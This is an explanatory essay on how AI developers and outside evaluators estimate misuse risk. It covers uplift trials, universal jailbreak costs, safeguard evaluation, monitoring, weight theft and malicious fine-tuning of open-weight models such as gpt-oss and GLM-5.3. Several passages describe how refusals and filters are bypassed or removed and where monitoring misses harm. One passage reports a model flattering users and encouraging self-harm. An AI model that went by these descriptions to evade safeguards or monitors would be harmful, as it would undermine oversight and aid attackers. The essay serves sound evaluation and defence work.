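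Which question this result answers depends on which safeguards were on. Hong and colleagues state that the models ran without safety classifiers, so filters can't explain the lack of uplift. They don't mention removing refusal training, and the models probably still had it. The training is unlikely to have made much difference, because the participants used a non-pathogenic virus and a harmless strain of bacteria, and requests for help growing ordinary laboratory cells give a model little reason to refuse.

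The same models might have refused to help with a dangerous virus. The trial comes close to a raw-model estimate for novices doing harmless laboratory work, but it doesn't show what they could have done with a helpful-only model and a real pathogen. It is also relevant to the public products of mid-2025, since adding filters to the same models would not have given these novices more help.

Even for the harmless tasks, the estimate is imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large hindrance and a doubling of success. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Does frontier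 AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the AI group, which had higher success rates in four of the five. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

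The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one of the trial's co-authors explains that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, and so may underestimate what the model could do in the real world.

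Whether this counts as weak elicitation depends on the attacker. The participants' clumsiness is realistic for a novice who has never used AI for laboratory work, but the trial underestimates how much the AI would help an attacker who has months to practise or can get better tools from someone else. More use doesn't necessarily help, though, since participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

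Claude Opus 4 was among the models available in the laboratory trial. Its users had scored two and a half times as high as controls on written plans, but access to AI in the laboratory made no detectable difference to whether participants completed the core tasks. Filters can't explain the contrast because neither trial had them running. More likely explanations are the difference between planning a task and carrying it out, and the small number of people who finished.

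These trials are also slow and expensive. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million and says preparation took a team of four more than a year. Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they have to estimate a new model's uplift largely from automated tests and from trials of older models, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

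### Why a score from the public product is different

Someone who tests a model through its public product can't carry out most of this procedure. They can't switch off the filters or obtain a helpful-only version, and they may not know which safeguard stopped a given answer. Sending hundreds of dangerous requests from one account also makes the tester look like an attacker, so the company may close the account or tighten its filters partway through the test. If the filters are tightened, the later tasks will be run against stronger safeguards than the earlier ones.

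A success through the safeguarded product still sets a minimum for the estimate of what the unprotected model can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, despite the models' existing safeguards, novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, and in some cases outperformed experts. If the study had found no uplift, the researchers could not have told from the scores alone whether the models lacked the ability or the safeguards had hidden it.

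### How outside evaluators obtain unprotected versions

Outsiders can normally get an unprotected version of a closed model only with the developer's consent. In 2025 and 2026, developers gave this consent mostly through contracts and joint research. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing helpful-only and standard versions of Claude. Anthropic also gave a bioengineering and biosecurity expert two days with several helpful-only versions to judge whether Opus 4 could help experts design new biological threats.

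Joint research can open access to several companies' models at once, as it did in the laboratory trial. The Frontier Model Forum funded part of the trial, and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped design and run it. Participants could use all three companies' models without safety classifiers, but Hong and colleagues don't describe a similar arrangement for refusals.

Government institutes usually work through voluntary agreements. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with developers. These agreements can give an institute access to a model before its release. But an unreleased model may already have its refusals and filters, so early access alone isn't enough to estimate what the unprotected model can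 do.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators sufficient access to their models, including "unmitigated versions where appropriate", as Hurel and colleagues describe it. The code doesn't define appropriate access, so evaluators and developers have to negotiate it case by case.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make these negotiations clearer. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. At the middle level, they see some of the model's internal workings and may be able to fine-tune it. At the highest, they have full access to the weights. Wider access can reduce false negatives, or findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has.

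Whether the safeguards are off doesn't depend only on the evaluator's level of access. An evaluator who can only send prompts can still estimate what the unprotected model can do if the prompts go to a helpful-only version with no filters. An evaluator with the weights doesn't need to ask for a special version, because they can train the refusals away, but they also have to supply the harness and tools.

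Developers have reason to be cautious, because a thief could target any unprotected copy or account outside the company. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access each test needs, and only for a limited time. A short test reduces the chance of a leak but leaves evaluators less time to find the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full ability.

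## Measuring the product with its filters on

Customers of the public product never get the unprotected versions that developers lend to evaluators. To estimate what a customer could obtain, testers try to get dangerous help with the safeguards running. They want to know how much useful help an attacker can get before the developer notices and steps in, and how much time and money that takes.

### What the test has to include

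The test has to run the whole pipeline, because separate tests of each layer don't show how well the layers work together. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of attacks and an output filter also stops 90%. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks get through both, but if they fail on the same attacks, 10% do. Only a test with both layers running can show how much their failures overlap. Testers also have to confirm that the filters are on for the traffic in question. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters didn't run on one of its channels for eleven months.

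The attackers in the test have to adapt, because real attackers change their approach when it fails. A *red team* is a group of people whose job is to get past the safeguards and show the developer how they did it. If it only sends prepared prompts and counts the refusals, it will underestimate what real attackers can do. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research organisation, shows how large the difference can be. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts helped to design, and tried them on four leading models. It counted an attack as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area, such as biology or cybersecurity. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (1.8%) and 231 of the expert-guided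 ones (46%) met that standard.

Testers also have to grade the help that gets through. A jailbroken answer may be vague or wrong, and some products give a flagged user a weaker answer instead of a refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes this fallback, which users are told about, and another category of safeguards that users were not told about. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic soon stopped silently degrading answers about training frontier models. Before that change, a tester could have mistaken the degraded answers for a lack of ability in the model.

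Finally, the test has to allow for the chance that the developer detects the attacker. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker who needs 20 attempts has about a 36% chance of finishing on the same account. Whether a ban matters depends on how hard it is to open another account. Outsiders can seldom measure any of this because independent researchers have no access to the monitoring systems of frontier companies, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out.

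### Why a refusal rate is not enough

The most common public measurement is much simpler. Testers send a fixed list of harmful requests and report the share that the product declines. A product that declines 990 out of 1,000 has a refusal rate of 99%, whether the ten failures are unrelated accidents that an attacker couldn't repeat on the request that matters or all come from one method that works on almost anything. In the second case, anyone who learns the method can use most of the raw model's capabilities.

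A fixed list of prompts also doesn't test what a persistent attacker could do. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* acknowledges that it uses artificial single prompts and doesn't test sustained interactions. An attacker can split a task into parts that look harmless, return the next day, or ask a different product for the part that the first one withheld. If testers count only refusals, they record an answer from Fable 5's weaker fallback model as a success for the attacker, however little it helped. Bowen and colleagues relied on a refusal rate when they judged o1 suitable for a controlled interface, but that rate couldn't show how long an attacker would need to get past the refusals.

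The cost of a working attack is more informative. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200. FAR.AI used only public techniques, so it presents its standard as a minimum that a product should meet. Someone with a new technique might pay far less than $14,200.

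Refusal lists are still useful because they are easy to run and repeatable. A developer can run one after every update and quickly find out if a filter has stopped working.

### The UK institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards as well as models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in early 2025, sets out a five-step procedure.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy might forbid customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent customers from doing so, and it should name the attackers that the developer has in mind.
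2. The developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a person with access from getting harmful help, some keep people from gaining access, and some maintain the others over time. Protection against theft of the weights falls outside the procedure.
3. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of its parts, fixed lists of requests, and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or check it.
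4. The developer plans regular reassessment, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute wants outsiders to review this justification.

The first step is important because nobody can judge whether the evidence is sufficient until the developer has said what it should show. A red team can test the claim that "a person with no training in biology can't get substantial help within three months", whereas "the model resists jailbreaks" is hard to prove wrong.

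The procedure doesn't include a method for turning the evidence into a level of risk. If a red team needs 40 hours to get one dangerous answer, the developer still has to decide whether 40 hours is a lot.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) works through that last calculation for a hypothetical developer. Several of its authors work at the UK institute. The developer has already found that the raw model could meaningfully help with a large-scale attack, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the risk below a set threshold.

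The attacker is a novice, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of the attack. The red team then tries to get each one answered, in any order and any wording. Graders score the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours of effort to requests fulfilled.

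The developer tests account bans separately, because banning the red team would interrupt its search for jailbreaks. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team determines the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. If replacing an account took three days, each ban would add three days.

Clymer and colleagues also consider the contractors' incentives. Contractors get a bonus for defeating the safeguards, and they should not own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer that the product pass.

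The next stage converts effort into risk. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts in a year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of all lengths. The product adds the difference between R with the safeguarded assistant and R with none.

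The red team's results enter through p(t). If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs E(r) days of evasion to get *r* requests answered, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the success curve for the unprotected model and p_post is the curve for the filtered product. Under this equation, safeguards delay the attacker but don't change how much each answer helps. At the paper's illustrative rate of three useful requests a day, 90 requests take 30 days with the unprotected model. If evading the filters takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 90 days instead of 30.

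The paper leaves most other inputs to experts, so the following table uses invented figures. In this example, getting each day's worth of answers takes two further days of evasion, and anything equivalent to less than two weeks of work without safeguards achieves nothing.

| Length of attempt | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success with the raw model | Success with the filtered product |
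|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% (equivalent to 10 unprotected days) |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% (equivalent to 30) |
| 180 days | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% (equivalent to 60) |
| Weighted average | | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |

With 20 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each success, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year with no assistant, 800 with the raw model and 200 with the filtered product. The filtered product adds 100 deaths a year, compared with 700 for the raw model. Most of the reduction comes from novices who give up, so the result depends heavily on f(t), an estimate of how patient would-be attackers are, and nobody has good data on that.

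### The assumptions that carry the most weight

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing its figures cautiously enough. This is easier for some of the assumptions than for others.

The model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that each attempt is independent. But a jailbreak that one person posts online helps everyone who reads it, and news that an AI can help may tempt people who would never have tried otherwise. Righetti's forecast allowed for the second effect. In the invented example, doubling the attempts after release would raise deaths with the filtered product from 200 to 400, so the product would add 300 deaths instead of 100.

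Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. The model uses the same *D* with and without the assistant, but an assistant that helped an attacker choose a deadlier pathogen would raise *D*.

The model also assumes that an attacker makes the same requests, in the same order, as someone with the unprotected model. An attacker could instead ask the filtered product the easy questions and look elsewhere for the rest. Allowing the red team to start with the easiest requests only partly accounts for this. The equation also fails if evasion takes so long that p_post falls below the chance of success with no AI at all, because the product then appears to prevent attacks. A real attacker would stop using it, so the developer should never let the filtered curve fall below the curve for no assistant.

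The limit of three useful requests a day makes sense for a novice who does laboratory work between questions. It makes much less sense for cyberattacks, because an AI agent can make hundreds of requests in an hour. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to sustain where a few requests or a few days are enough to cause serious harm.

Cautious assumptions can greatly inflate a risk estimate. If a developer doubles each of five uncertain inputs that multiply together, the final estimate is 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would raise false alarms, and they describe their own as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model is more useful for showing which uncertainties matter than for producing a figure that a developer could safely compare with a threshold.

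### How long a developer has to react

The paper's best idea is probably its treatment of time. A product that passes its tests can become dangerous the day someone publishes a universal jailbreak, so the developer simulates that event. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the pace possible without filters. In the invented example, a novice 90 days into an attempt has a 2% chance of success, and another 60 days with the filters defeated would raise that to 6%.

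Because attempts take weeks or months, the risk rises gradually. In the paper's simulation, it takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk rise, so if a jailbreak stays private for more than two months, a fix that takes the full month would come too late. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers.

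To notice new jailbreaks in time, the developer keeps the red team working after release and pays outsiders who report them. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when they are priced within a novice's $30,000 budget. FAR.AI's unsuccessful search of the two strongest products cost about $14,200, so a novice with the full budget could search for about twice as long.

### Anthropic's evidence in February 2026

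Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 applies similar reasoning to real products, though without a comparable equation. For its more capable models, Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers that check inputs and outputs during a conversation. It tests them through a bounty programme that pays up to $45,000 for a jailbreak and judges each one on 8 questions. More than 100 testers are active in a typical month. Anthropic also searches for jailbreaks that are already circulating and fixes the weaknesses it finds.

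Anthropic argues that a novice who wants a chemical or biological weapon needs help with many steps, so a trick that works on one question is of little use. The novice also lacks the skill to invent a general jailbreak and would have to find one that is already known. Such jailbreaks are scarce if they are highly effective, and Anthropic tries to block them when they appear. It therefore rates the risk of known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

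Published research on the classifiers supports part of this. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a version that reads both sides of the conversation cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. The company then put a classifier that needs little computing power in front of it, a two-stage design like OpenAI's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary production traffic.

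Requiring a jailbreak to answer all eight questions is a lenient test of the filters. A jailbreak that works on 90% of dangerous requests has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of answering all eight with one try at each. For a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests, roughly FAR.AI's threshold, the chance is 10%. Testers can retry, so they will do better than this. But the headline result still leaves out what an attacker gains from full answers to six of the eight questions.

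A bounty of $45,000 is more than Clymer's novice could pay, so someone who finds a jailbreak and wants money has good reason to sell it to Anthropic. People who want to use the jailbreak themselves, or who work for a richer buyer, don't have that reason. The programme is therefore better evidence about jailbreaks that reach the public than about those a small group keeps to itself.

Besides the filters, the rating also covers the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which has lighter protections. The evidence makes low risk plausible for novices using Opus 4.6, but it gives much less assurance about a skilled attacker who can develop a jailbreak and keep it secret.

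### How quickly the finding expires

By the autumn, the product was no longer sold in quite the same form. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a more capable model with stricter filters, and those filters changed within days. According to the Understanding AI article, the question "What is protein?" was initially passed from Fable 5 to the weaker model. By the time the article was published, the same question got a normal answer, so a refusal rate measured on the first day would already have been out of date.

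Anthropic warned in its safeguards report of May 2025 that its defences might become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapted. The plan in that report included *offline monitoring*, or reviewing conversations after they have taken place. By February 2026 the company was putting less emphasis on this measure, and the *Risk Report*'s summary of its main protections against these weapons doesn't mention it.

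In October, Anthropic described a new monitoring method in which Claude, after answering, writes a short assessment of whether the conversation involved potential harm. The user doesn't see this assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system had been running on a large share of Claude's traffic since June. On Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

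The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, and both may miss the same harmful conversations. If the stronger classifier found 80% of all harmful conversations, we could be sure only that self-assessment would find at least 62% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harm when users deliberately try to get around the safeguards, as a determined attacker would.

The false positives help explain why the system only flags conversations and doesn't block them. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would catch 780 of these. If the 1% means the share of all other conversations that self-assessment flags by mistake, it would also flag almost 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers could sort through those flags with further automated checks, but blocking on the same signal would interrupt one harmless conversation in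 a hundred, which is twenty times the refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Better monitoring raises the chance of a ban and so lengthens E(r) in the safety case. An old measurement can therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it. In November Anthropic also began offering some business customers automated checks across many requests. Until then, customers whose data the company didn't keep had only checks on single requests, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains. So two customers using the same model in the same month could have been using systems with different chances of detection.

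### What a public refusal index measures

In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which combines five tests. Four come from public evaluations, and the company built the fifth to test whether models still refuse when users try common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would rank first.

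One of the five draws on Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to get past safeguards, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A panel of language models grades the answers against a rubric written for each prompt. This is much better than searching for "I can't help with that", and the paired prompts make it harder for a developer to raise its score by refusing everything.

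A combined score can still hide the share of harmful requests that a product lets through, which is the figure that matters for misuse. Suppose, as an illustration, that refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones counts for one third. A product that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90. A product that refuses 90% and answers 90% also scores 90, but it lets through twice as many harmful requests.

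Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own interface, so any filters the developer runs there can affect the result. To that extent, the index measures the model and its filters together. It can help a business choose between products, or show that one has fallen far behind. It doesn't estimate how long a patient attacker would need to succeed, and Artificial Analysis leaves more sophisticated attacks to later versions.

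The index also begins with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Real misuse is often less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic described a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic's systems blocked it. The company accepted that such research could lead to better vaccines, but the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. A list of plainly harmful requests does not show how a product handles such a case.

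Open-weight models go through the same tests on local computers, without safety classifiers. This matches what someone who downloads the weights has before any fine-tuning. But a closed model's score can then reflect a whole system, while an open model's score reflects only its refusal training.

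## Stolen weights and openly released weights

Deployment filters offer no protection once an attacker has the weights, even if the developer released the filters with them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes these filters as valuable but notes that anyone with the model can trivially disable them. The 1,700 hours of red-teaming on Anthropic's classifiers therefore provide no assurance about a stolen copy of Claude.

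According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has a model's weights also needs its architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The architecture, which is the layout of the network, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

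Both routes call for a raw-model estimate, but the rest of the calculation differs. Theft may never happen, and if it does, the first people to benefit will probably be few, skilled and well funded. The developer can make theft less likely by spending more on security. An open release is certain because the developer chooses it. Anyone can download the weights, and the developer can't take them back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

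A theft can also turn into an open release if the thief publishes the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In the earlier invented example, a 2% chance of theft added 0.012 expected successes. If one theft in ten ended with the weights online and 1,000 attackers downloading them, the leaks would add 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 × 3%, or 0.06 expected successes, which is five times the original figure. An estimate that considers only the first thief may therefore leave out most of the risk.

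### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, about how attackers might steal weights and how companies could stop them. It sorted attackers into five classes by the size of operation they could mount, and defined a security level for each class. A company at a given level can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class and the classes below it.

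| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Typical operation | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and company insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
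| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Many of the measures RAND recommends restrict who and what can access the weights. A company can keep fewer copies, give fewer people access, and make the remaining access points resistant to copying. It can also limit how fast data leaves the data centre, because frontier weights take up terabytes while the answers a model sends to its users are small. If the only outgoing connection carried one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the company time to notice.

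In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. A company selling access to a model can't disconnect it, because it has to be online to serve customers.

The levels indicate which classes of attacker would probably fail to steal the weights, but an estimate of the probability of theft also needs the chance that each class will try.

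### Combining capability with the chance of theft

A developer can estimate the risk separately for each class of thief and add up the results:

expected added harm = sum over thieves of (chance of theft × attackers who gain × added chance of success × harm per success)

The figures in this table are invented, and the harm is in deaths.

| Thief | Chance of theft in a year | Attackers who gain | Added chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected added deaths |
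|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1% | 20 | 3 points | 1,000 | 6 |
| Insider who publishes the weights | 0.2% | 1,000 | 3 points | 1,000 | 60 |
| State weapons programme | 5% | 1 | 2 points | 100,000 | 100 |

Better security lowers the chances of theft but leaves the other columns unchanged. If the developer prevents 90% of thefts by criminals and insiders but can't stop the state, the total falls from 166 expected deaths to about 107, so nearly two thirds of the risk remains.

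The added chance of success in each row has to be estimated for the raw model and the type of attacker in that row. Trials with novices could provide the estimates for the first two rows. The third row needs a trial that compares specialists working with and without the model, because a state programme already employs people who know what a novice would have to ask. If the model adds nothing to the specialists' work, the third row is zero and the developer can concentrate on the other two.

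### The thieves that ASL-3 security leaves out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used that reasoning to decide how well to guard the weights. Version 2.2 applied from May 2025 until the company replaced it in February 2026. It set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, including a security standard against theft by non-state attackers.

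The ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, the few non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with continuing access to the systems that process the weights. The standard came close to RAND's security level 3 but didn't cover all the insiders that level includes.

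As a condition of excluding states, Anthropic had to test, after applying ASL-3, whether the model had reached the next threshold, at which it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that had its own experts. The company expected that threshold to require ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. If the tests showed that the model was below the threshold, a state might still steal it but would gain little help towards such weapons.

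This is a reasonable use of a raw-model estimate, but it depends on a clear negative result, which Anthropic couldn't confidently give for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A threshold about novices can't replace that result, because it concerns how many more people could attempt an attack. A state would gain from faster work or a new weapon design, and a trial of whether novices write better plans measures neither.

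A state might also want the model for something other than these weapons. Version 2.2 required only ASL-3 security for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and a separate argument that the company had controlled the risks from the model's own goals. Yet a government trying to catch up in AI would have an obvious use for such a model. The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised to keep assessing that ability, saying that the right threshold and safeguards were still unclear and that the same skills might help defenders. So the follow-up test could correctly show that a state's weapons scientists would gain little from the model even if its hackers and AI researchers would gain a great deal.

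### Worst-case training before an open release

A developer has to consider how people will modify openly released weights, though it doesn't have to estimate the chance that someone gets them. Casper and colleagues note that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Users can also train a model to be better at a dangerous task. To estimate the worst case, the developer therefore has to do that training itself before publishing the weights.

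OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could use a web browser. For cybersecurity, it worked in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden string of text.

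They assumed a strong attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, a large computing budget and the ability to collect data on the dangerous subject. Even so, the altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. ("High" is one level below "Critical", the level Astra reached.) OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored close to it. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but wouldn't substantially advance it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

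The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave extra training in biology to gpt-oss but not to the other models. Those models would probably have scored higher after similar training, so the difference in scores probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

The comparison with o3 is less reliable because it depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the threshold. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss too. The company was also assessing a product it wanted to release.

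A better-funded adversary, such as a state programme, could go further than OpenAI did. It could train the model on unpublished laboratory records and pay specialists to correct the model's answers step by step. It could also buy more computing power, connect the model to its own design software, or wait for better training methods and apply them to the same weights. Wallace and colleagues' results are good evidence of what a capable attacker could do in mid-2025, and a lower bound on what later attackers could achieve.

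Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can do is make harmful training burdensome. The cost of that training is therefore worth reporting. A dangerous ability that appeared after $10,000 of training would be far more worrying than one that appeared after $10 million, just as a $58 jailbreak is more worrying than a $14,200 one.

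### GLM-5.3

OpenAI's study found little reason to hold gpt-oss back. The results for GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released a year later, were more worrying. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Anthropic each published an assessment of the model.

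CAISI published first, on 17 September, and found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then. It placed the model about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

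Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders. On ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap that small. On a harder internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Earlier models, including GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded on none of these tasks.

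Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. In another test, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

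Fasano and colleagues then tested GLM-5.3's refusals. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when they presented it differently and 92% of the time when they also manipulated the model's input. A version with altered weights complied in every case. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the alteration cut the refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same. Outside developers published their own altered versions within days of the launch.

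The same attacks didn't succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, but that is partly because customers don't have Claude's weights and so can't alter them. Someone who stole the weights could try the same alteration, and nothing in this test suggests that it would fail.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Evidence that open weights are dangerous helps its business as well as its case for regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the company was considering a stock-market listing at the time. CAISI may be biased in a different way, since it is an American government body judging a Chinese product. But it doesn't sell models, and Anthropic's capability results broadly match its assessment.

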